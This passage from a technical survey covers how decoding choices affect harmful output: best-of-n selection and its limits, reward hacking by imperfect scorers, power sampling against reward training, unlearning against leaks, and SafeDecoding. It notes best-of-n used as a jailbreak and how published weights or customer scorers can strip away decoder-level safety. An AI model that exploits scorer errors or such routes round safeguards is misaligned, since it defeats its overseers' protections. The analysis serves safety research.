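The studies also differ in how they truncate the distribution. When a refusal opening is very probable, top-p sampling can remove every alternative, while sampling without truncation sometimes picks one. Larsen used no truncation, Fraser and colleagues used min-p, and Howard and colleagues used the default settings for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. With its default top-p of 0.9, that model wrote incoherent text in 70.5% of answers at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2, so the researchers switched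 it to a different truncation method.

A reasoning model's output usually begins with reasoning about the request rather than a refusal. Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before any PreSafe training, on the StrongREJECT requests. It gave harmful answers to 70.9% of them with reasoning switched on and 3.1% with it switched off. The first few tokens of such a model's output may do little to determine whether it refuses, so a test of sampling settings has to follow the reasoning through to the final answer.

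## What does picking the best of several samples add?

A system can also draw several answers to the same request and choose among them. In best-of-n, it draws $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently and returns the one that a scorer rates highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \hat{r}(x, y_i)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the scorer's rating. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. MBR decoding also selects among samples, but it compares them with each other, so its standard comes from the learned distribution. A separate scorer applies its own standard, so it is a third possible source of unwanted behaviour, alongside the model and the sampler.

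### A limit on the harm

Selection can return a bad answer only if at least one of the $n$ samples is bad. If $p$ is the per-query risk, the rate of bad answers is therefore at most

$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np$$

The left side is the repetition formula for $n$ independent samples. The right side adds up $n$ risks of $p$, which counts a set with several bad answers more than once, so it is never too low. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per sample and 16 samples, the rate of bad answers cannot exceed 0.16% with any scorer.

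A scorer reaches the limit only if it ranks bad answers above all good ones. An attacker who keeps sampling until a harmful answer appears is such a scorer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites work that used best-of-n as an effective jailbreaking method.

For other scorers, the rate depends on where the scorer ranks the bad output. Beirami and colleagues give the exact formula. If the outputs ranked below the bad output have total probability $b$, best-of-n returns the bad output with probability $(b+p)^n - b^n$. This is the chance that no sample ranks above the bad output, minus the chance that all samples rank below it. The table applies the formula to the artificial query with 49 outputs, including one bad output that has a probability of 4%.

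| Scorer | Bad answers with $n = 16$ | Bad answers with $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the bad output last | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| Chooses at random | 4% | 4% |
| Ranks three good outputs above the bad one | 19% | 0.2% |
| Ranks the bad output first | 48% | 98% |

In the first row, best-of-16 returns the bad output only if all 16 samples are bad, which has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-23}$. With many samples, only the very top of the ranking matters. The third scorer ranks the bad output above 45 of the 48 good ones, but it does almost no harm with 100 samples, because they nearly always include one of the three good outputs ranked higher.

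As with any other decoder, a tester can measure the scorer's contribution by comparing the rate of bad answers among all samples with the rate among the returned ones.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Developers often judge a selection rule by how far its outputs diverge from the model's original distribution, because a small KL divergence suggests that the system keeps most of the model's abilities. For best-of-n, many papers calculated the divergence as

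$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not always the true value. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability and the scorer prefers one of them. As $n$ grows, the system returns the preferred answer almost every time, so the divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when $n$ samples are unlikely to contain the same text twice, as is usual for long answers.

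The bound is the same for every scorer, so it doesn't show whether a scorer removes the bad output or favours it. It is also a weak limit on harm. A divergence of 1.84 nats would by itself allow the bad output's share to rise from 4% to about 74%, but the share can't exceed 48% because the bad output can be picked only if it is among the samples.

A high win rate for best-of-n does not show that its answers are better if the scorer that picks them also judges the comparison. When a best-of-n answer competes with one fresh sample, the fresh sample is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n+1$ answers. Without ties, it ranks first with probability $1/(n+1)$, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. For $n = 16$ that is 94%, whether or not the scorer's preferences are sensible.

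### When higher ratings mean worse answers

Drawing more samples always raises the scorer's average rating of the returned answer, but true quality may rise at first and then fall. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. It can happen without any change to the model, and a single scoring error can cause it.

Suppose the qualities of the 48 good outputs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer ranks these outputs correctly but places the bad output, which has a quality of 0, above them all. The average quality of the returned answer is then approximately $0.96^n \times n/(n+1)$, the chance that no sample is bad multiplied by the average quality of the best of $n$ good outputs.

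| Samples | Average percentile in the scorer's ranking | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 94 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 98 | 0.07 |

The first few samples mostly give the scorer more good outputs to choose from, but later ones mainly raise the chance of drawing an output that it scores too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with the small scorers and measured true quality with the large one. The gain in true quality followed

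$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak came at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. The decline is therefore much slower than in the artificial example. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then used it to predict the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

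Larger scorers and more training data led to better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The gain at the best $n$ grew slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that formula, achieving the same improvement again as from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That figure is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest scorer almost as well and would require only 150 million.

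### Choosing the number of samples

If quality peaks at some number of samples, a developer can try to stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as a fall in expected true quality beyond some setting while the scorer's rating and the divergence keep rising. They call the setting where the fall begins the hacking threshold. In the artificial example, the threshold is five samples, which do exactly as well as four.

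Their method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, works as follows for best-of-n:

1. Collect a set of answers with both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, for instance from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each of the scorer's ratings with its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate the average true quality for any $n$, using the fact that best-of-n returns an answer at percentile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$.
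4. Find the $n$ at which the average stops rising.

The same method can tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ samples at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat{r}}$. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and at $\lambda = 0$ the scorer has no effect. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples each time. It has only one parameter to tune and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between rating and divergence.

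One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the scorer's ranking deliberately reversed at the top. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples. A more realistic test used small scorers trained on labels from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where hacking occurred, the tuned settings reached the peak in true quality and avoided the decline after it. Where a scorer consistently conflicted with true quality, the best setting was to ignore the scorer.

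The method needs true ratings, which developers often lack. It also assumes that quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good if the scorer puts them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chosen answer is then good 41% of the time with one sample, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 63% again with 100. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the better results at larger $n$.

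Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more limited result in *Whether or Where?*. As $n$ grows, average quality switches between rising and falling at most as many times as quality does from the bottom of the scorer's ranking to the top. If quality rises all the way up the ranking, taking more samples never lowers average quality. An inaccurate scorer can meet this condition. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true rating, which makes every rating wrong but leaves the ranking correct.

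### Which scorers fail at the top

When the scorer picks the best of 64 samples, there is a 47% chance that the returned answer is in the top 1% of the model's answers by score. An average measure of the scorer's accuracy, such as how often it agrees with people about which of two answers is better, mostly reflects its accuracy on the other 99%.

What happens at the top depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes. Gao and colleagues had already shown that if true quality and the scorer's error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, true quality rises along with the rating. The declines they observed must therefore have had another cause. Gui and colleagues work out several cases for true quality that has an upper and a lower limit:

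- With independent normal errors, quality keeps improving towards the maximum as $n$ grows. Very large errors are so rare that the highest ratings still go mostly to very good answers.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common, an extreme rating is usually the result of an extreme error. Quality eventually returns to that of a random sample.
- If errors are normal but largest for the worst answers, quality can end up below that of a random sample.

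They then looked for such failures in public data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. The top-ranked answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing short programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the loss was between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward model does not by itself prevent the problem.

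Reward hacking was therefore uncommon in these tests, but 32 answers are too few to reveal a rare fault. If a scorer is wrong only about the top 0.1% of answers, best-of-32 draws one of them at most 3.2% of the time, so accuracy can fall by no more than 3.2 points. With 1,000 samples, it would draw one 63% of the time. This is why Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the number of answers tested. They also found that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as their own measure of the top ranks, so the ordinary measure is more useful than the theory alone might suggest.

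*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots. Soft selection helped only modestly there, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

### Is best-of-n a good rule?

Two theoretical papers give different answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible selection rule even with the ideal $n$. They measure a scorer's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its ratings and true quality over the model's own samples. They judge a selection rule by its regret, which is how far the expected true quality of the responses it picks falls below that of a better policy.

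The average squared error can be small even when the rating of a rare answer is badly wrong. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top rating of 1, and all other ratings are correct and lower. The average squared error is then 1/10,000, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A single sample will almost never be that answer, but 10,000 samples include it 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns it.

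Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the regret of best-of-n is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where $C$ measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the model does. The first term shrinks because more samples make a good answer more likely to be among them. The second grows because they also make the scorer's rare mistakes more likely to matter. The best compromise, with $n$ proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, gives a regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible rule achieves one proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.01 against 0.001, again leaving out constants. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of $n$ closes this gap.

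Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing both measures. They measure the scorer's error as the share of answer pairs it ranks in the wrong order, counting ties as half. They judge a rule by its win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than a fresh sample from the model. By these measures, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

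The results are compatible because rare answers can greatly affect expected quality while barely changing win rate. Suppose most answers have a quality of about 0.5 and a few rare ones have a quality of 1. A rule that misses the rare ones and returns answers of quality 0.51 loses almost half the available quality but still wins most comparisons. Huang and colleagues use such rare, high-quality answers to prove that best-of-n falls short. When answers are either right or wrong, expected quality and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Both also find that too large an $n$ leads to reward hacking.

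Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal because people usually judge answers by comparing them, and answers may have no true numerical quality. Squared error also changes if a scorer doubles all its ratings, even though best-of-n would return the same answers. These are good reasons to use win rate when the aim is a more pleasing chat system. For unwanted behaviour, win rate leaves out too much because it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as the same loss, so a system could win 94% of comparisons and do serious harm in the other 6%.

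### Rules that limit the scorer's influence

In best-of-n, a larger $n$ both widens the search and gives the scorer more influence. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to return each answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\hat{r}(x, y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own probability, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers rated below the threshold drop out. Above it, an answer's probability grows only in proportion to its rating, so no answer can gain more than a fixed factor. Drawing more samples makes the system follow this formula more closely but does not raise the factor, so the guarantee on quality does not weaken.

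They compared the rule with best-of-n on several tasks, using up to 8,192 samples. These results are for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the model's own samples.

| Scorer | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
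| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule prevented the loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the rule, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ for each case but did not tune $n$ for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block report that best-of-n with a tuned $n$ mostly did better in those experiments, in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that rules that favour typical answers are too conservative and reject some unusual answers that are actually better. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right degree of caution depends on how the highest ratings are distributed, and adjusts it accordingly. Ratings alone may be a poor guide, though. Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures from the spread of the top ratings, without knowing which answers were correct, and did worse than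 chance.

Sriraman and Block offer a simpler rule. The system draws many samples, keeps the fraction $1/M$ with the highest ratings, and returns one of those at random. This can't raise any answer's probability by more than about a factor of $M$. So if a single sample is bad with probability $p$, the returned answer is bad with probability at most about $Mp$, no matter how many samples the system draws.

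In the artificial example, where the scorer's only mistake is to rank the bad output first, $M = 4$ means returning a random answer from the top quarter. The bad output makes up 4 of those 25 percentage points, so the system returns it 16% of the time. Average quality is about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for best-of-n at its peak, and it stays there as the number of samples grows. However, the developer still has to choose $M$ well. With $M = 25$, the system keeps only the top 4%, which consists entirely of the bad output.

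## Can decoding reproduce what training does?

A scorer that picks among a model's samples changes the system's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model on the scorer's ratings, so that it gives well-rated answers without the scorer. In theory, both methods can produce exactly the same distribution of answers, so the division between model and decoder depends partly on which method the developer chose.

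### Two routes to the same distribution

Reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, adjusts a model to raise the average rating of its answers. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write $p$ for the original model's distribution, $q$ for the trained model's and $r$ for the rating. For each input, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

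where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, training without the penalty would push all the probability onto the highest-rated answer. With the penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one substitution, which turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$.

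Soft best-of-n can approach the same distribution without training. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, it weights each sample from the original model by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the match improves with more samples.

For the artificial query with 49 outputs, if the scorer gives the bad output 0 and every good one 1, and $\beta = 1/4$, then each good output has a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, and the bad one has a weight of 1. Training that reached the optimum would cut the bad output's probability from 4% to 0.08%. A weighted choice among 1,000 samples from the original model, about 40 of them bad, also returns a bad answer about 0.08% of the time.

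Korbak and colleagues use this equivalence to distinguish between a wrong target and a poor approximation of a good one. The target $\pi^*$ may be wrong because the ratings do not capture what people want. This affects both methods alike, so switching from training to decoding cannot fix a bad scorer.

The approximations differ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence describes the limit of training with an explicit penalty, and doubts that it holds when developers simply stop training early. Reweighting can only promote answers that appear among the samples. If a good answer appears once in a million samples, a set of 1,000 will almost never include it.

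Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, reduce this problem by revising one answer repeatedly instead of drawing every answer afresh. Each step of their method, QAlign, works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer.
2. Let the model rewrite everything from that position on.
3. Accept the new version with probability $\min\left(1, \; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \times \text{old length}/\text{new length}\right)$, and otherwise keep the old one.

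After enough steps, the answers follow $\pi^*$. The model's probabilities do not appear in the rule, because the model already proposes rewrites in proportion to them. The method therefore works on any model that can continue a given text, even if its weights and probabilities are hidden.

Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and compared it with a preference-trained version of the same model. Across five test sets, QAlign made fewer errors on average, even when the trained model used the same amount of computation to draw many answers and take a majority vote. This shows that decoding can match training in usefulness, but not that the two distributions were the same, since both systems combined many samples into one answer. Faria and Smith also show that, under strong assumptions, ordinary best-of-n approximates the same kind of reweighting.

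### Sharpening whole answers

Reweighting does not need an outside scorer. The power distribution uses the model's own probabilities:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the power distribution is the learned distribution, and as $\alpha$ grows it concentrates on the mode. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the power distribution is also an optimum of reward training. If the rating of an answer is its log-probability, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $p \cdot e^{\log p/\beta} = p^{1 + 1/\beta}$ before rescaling. An exponent of 4 corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$.

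Lowering the temperature can have the opposite effect from raising the probabilities of whole outputs to a power, although the two operations look alike. In the example, the bad output is twice as probable as any of the 48 good ones. Raising all output probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as probable as each good one, so its share rises from 4% to 16/(16 + 48), or 25%. A temperature of 1/4 instead applies the fourth power to the probabilities of individual tokens. The bad token has a probability of 4% and the token that all good outputs share has 96%, so the bad output's share falls to about 0.0003%.

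The difference arises because temperature adds up the probability of everything that can follow a token and then applies the power, while the power distribution applies the power before adding. Splitting a token's probability among many continuations therefore greatly reduces its weight under the power distribution but has no effect under temperature. Tomihari and Sato express the exact gap in terms of how widely the continuations spread. In this example the odds differ by a factor of $48^3$, or about 110,000, which is the difference between odds of 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 3.

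### Power sampling against reward training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether power sampling could replace reward training for reasoning. They were motivated by evidence that such training mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already write. Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because the sum in its formula runs over every possible text, so they used a revision procedure like QAlign's. The system writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4, then tries ten times to rewrite the text from a random position. It accepts or rejects each rewrite by comparing $p^\alpha$ for the two versions, with a correction for how likely each rewrite was. It repeats this process, adding 192 tokens each time, up to 3,072 tokens.

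The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with $\alpha = 4$. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The reward-trained model learned only from mathematics problems, using a standard method called GRPO.

| Accuracy | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
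| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reward training on mathematics and did better on programming. It also kept more variety, and it solved more problems than the reward-trained model when each had many attempts per problem.

Low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500 and required no extra computation, while power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Power sampling's largest win over reward training is also weak evidence about sampling, because the training run had made the model worse at programming. On HumanEval, a Phi-3.5 model scored 21.3% before reward training, 13.4% after it, and 73.2% with power sampling.

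Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a different paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran the method on the same Qwen model and found smaller gains. It scored 73.1% on MATH500 and 32.4% on GPQA, slightly below the 33.1% from low-temperature sampling on GPQA. They suspected that rewriting from random positions mostly changes details, because the choice of approach comes early in a solution. Their version rewrites from places where the model suddenly becomes less certain of the next token, and it scored 79.0% on MATH500 and 34.1% on GPQA.

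### Did the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these gains do not come from the power distribution. They found that at high exponents, Karan and Du's procedure rarely accepts a rewrite unless it is more probable than the old text, so it moves towards probable answers and gets stuck there. A faster method, Power-SMC, develops many candidates in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run with 64 candidates, the final texts had only six different beginnings among them, and changing the exponent had little effect on how probable the texts were.

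To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution, which they could do because it is an optimum of reward training. They compared the results on MATH500 with simpler methods, again with $\alpha = 4$:

| Accuracy on MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
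| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-n by average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Trained to match the power distribution | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Matching the target more closely gave the best result for one model but did worse than Power-SMC for another. On GPQA, closer matching raised the Instruct model's score from 35.1% at low temperature to 41.0%, but it did not improve Phi's score.

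The basic Qwen model collapsed because the power distribution favours short texts, and training made its answers too short to be useful. A bias towards short texts also explains why so many translations had an empty mode. The samplers avoided this collapse because they did not reach the power distribution, much as narrow beams avoided empty translations by not finding the mode. On MATH500, answers from Karan and Du's sampler averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for the original model.

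The comparison with best-of-n is less settled. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-n at least as many tokens as their improved sampler. The sampler scored higher in all six settings when best-of-n used ordinary samples, and in five of six when it used low-temperature samples. A good revision procedure may therefore find better answers than simple selection does, but that would not show that the power distribution is the right target, since both methods favour probable text.

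### What an outside reward adds

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used the same method to train some models to write answers to which the original model gave high probability, and others to write correct answers. On easier problems, sharpening during decoding sometimes did nearly as well as training for correct answers. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on harder problems from the AIME and a similar contest, HMMT.

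| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampler, $\alpha = 1$ | 22.4% | 16.0% | 5.5% |
| Power sampler, $\alpha = 4$ | 27.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Trained for probable answers, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
| The same, end of training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Trained for correct answers, end of training | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

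Power sampling scored 4 to 12 points below the original model at $\alpha = 1$, where the two should match because the power distribution is the learned distribution. This suggests that something in the implementation lowered accuracy at every exponent, so the results are doubtful evidence that power sampling itself makes the model worse.

The trained models are better evidence. Training for probable answers helped at first and then did harm, even though the models kept improving on the objective, so the objective can't be used to decide when to stop. Training for correct answers stayed stable. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of the training texts, the collapse largely disappeared, which confirms that the preference for short texts caused it.

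### When sharpening raises the rate of a behaviour

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give a formula that accounts for these mixed results. Let $P$ be the probability of a correct answer under the power distribution, and let $\delta$ be the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1 - P)\,\delta$$

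Sharpening helps on a question if correct answers are on average more probable than incorrect ones, and hurts if they are less probable. The best exponent therefore varies from question to question. Among 20 MATH500 questions, one had its highest accuracy at $\alpha = 16$, while another had already reached 100% at $\alpha = 2$. As an extreme case, Tomihari and Sato ran power sampling on a network with random weights and found that its answers became more probable but none were correct.

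These experiments measured reasoning, so applying their results to harmful behaviour is an inference. The formula applies to any property that an answer either has or lacks. In the 49-output example, the bad output is more probable than each good one, so its share rises from 4% at $\alpha = 1$ to 25% at 4 and 84% at 8. A short stock refusal is probably much more probable than any one wording of a long harmful answer, so sharpening might make refusals more common. A memorised password has only one wording, so sharpening might also make leaks more common.

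### Moving a decoder's effect into the model

Tomihari and Sato used power sampling to answer 500 mathematics problems and then trained the original model to imitate the answers. Training raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling. At a temperature of 1/4, the trained model reached 72.2%, slightly above the 71.4% that the original model achieved with power sampling. Training did not cause the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw, probably because the model learned from the sampler's actual output rather than the power distribution itself.

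In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a model trained in a related way scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 with a single answer than the published result for power sampling with 64 candidates. Some uses still need a different target. For systems that combine several samples into one answer, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) changes the target to keep the samples varied, which these systems need.

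### What this means for blame

The same output can therefore lead to different diagnoses. The table applies the test introduced at the start, which compares ancestral samples with the deployed system's answers, to four versions of the 49-output example.

| Bad output in the learned distribution | Decoder | Bad answers users see | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Reweighting by a good scorer | 0.08% | The decoder suppresses it |
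| 0.08%, after reward training | Ancestral sampling | 0.08% | The decoder passes it on |
| 4% | Power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ | 25% | The decoder amplifies it |
| 25%, after training to imitate power sampling | Ancestral sampling | 25% | The model is at fault |

Users of the first two systems see the same answers at the same rates, and so do users of the last two. We can say definitely whether a behaviour comes from the model or the decoder, but only after specifying which model and which decoder we mean.

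Whether a change is made in training or in decoding still matters in practice, partly because of compute. Training is done once, but a decoder's extra work is repeated for every answer. The preference training in Faria and Smith's comparison took about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Generating about a billion tokens with the same model would take as many, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, and a busy service would soon exceed that.

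The two systems also differ in who can control their behaviour. If a developer publishes the weights of the first system, anyone can run the model without the scorer, and the 4% returns, whereas removing the effect of training takes further training. Customers who cannot change a company's weights can still reweight its model's answers with their own scorer, as QAlign does, and that scorer need not favour harmless answers.

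Finally, the location affects testing. A tester who sees only finished answers cannot tell the first two systems apart, however many answers they collect, but one with raw samples from the model would quickly find the hidden 4%. A result for the trained model under ancestral sampling stays valid until the weights or the sampling software change, but the reweighted system also needs retesting whenever its developer changes the scorer, the strength of the reweighting or the number of samples.

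## Where should safety measures sit?

A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can retrain the model, change the decoder or check the text before the user sees it. These options differ in which harmful answers they can prevent, what resources they need and who can undo them.

| Measure | What it can remove | Main cost | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The probability of harmful answers, under any decoder | A training run and sometimes lost knowledge | Anyone with the weights and some skill |
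| Decoding | Harmful answers that the usual decoder would return | A few percent more time per answer | Anyone who chooses the decoder |
| Output check | Harmful answers that the check recognises | A second model and some blocked harmless answers | Anyone who runs the system |

### Training against the model's own leaks

Unlearning methods usually train a model against a fixed list of texts. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this makes those particular texts less likely but leaves other wordings of the same facts, which sampling can still produce. Their method, RULE, keeps adding the model's own leaks to the list:

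1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method for a while.
2. Sample several answers from the current model to each question about the facts it should forget.
3. Score each answer against the correct one, and add the answers above a threshold to the list of texts to forget. Extend a second list, of texts to keep, in a similar way.
4. Train the model on both lists, then return to step 2.

The training in step 4 minimises

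$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}[\ell_r]$$

where $\ell_f$ penalises the model for remembering the first list, $\ell_r$ penalises it for losing the second, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. RULE can use the penalties of any existing unlearning method. For TOFU, the questions about invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues used those of a standard method called GradDiff.

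| TOFU, temperature 1, no truncation | leak@1 | leak@128 | Score on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| GradDiff alone | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |

RULE almost eliminated the leaks without damaging the knowledge the model was meant to keep. PMC, the next best method at 128 samples, had a leak@128 of 0.149 and lowered the model's score on that knowledge to 0.235.

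The last row suggests that RULE teaches the model to avoid the correct answers rather than to forget them. A model that never saw the facts still guesses many of them in 128 attempts, while the RULE model gives correct answers far less often. This avoidance could itself reveal information. If a question has only five plausible answers and one never appears in a thousand samples, an attacker has good reason to suspect that it is correct. RULE also finds leaks during training with the same kind of automatic score that is used to measure its success, so it may leave leaks that such scores miss.

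RULE did less well on MUSE-News, the set of BBC articles. Its leak@128 was 0.68, against 0.79 for the best of the other methods, and its score on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 0.32 to 0.20, the lowest in the comparison. Because MUSE-News consists of whole articles rather than questions and answers like TOFU, the researchers first had to generate questions from them. The method can only find leaks that those questions bring out, which may explain part of the difference.

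Training that only makes a model less random does not have the same effect. Scholten and colleagues had proposed adding a penalty to NPO that concentrates probability on fewer tokens. In the TOFU test, this version had a leak@128 of 0.764, slightly worse than NPO without the penalty, at 0.745.

### Changing the first tokens

A safety measure in the decoder can work without changing the model's weights. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" by far the most probable first token, tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the top candidates.

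They fine-tune a copy of the model, called the expert, on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of every answer, the decoder considers only candidates that rank high in both models. It replaces each candidate's probability with

$$p(v) + \alpha \, \big(p_{\text{expert}}(v) - p(v)\big)$$

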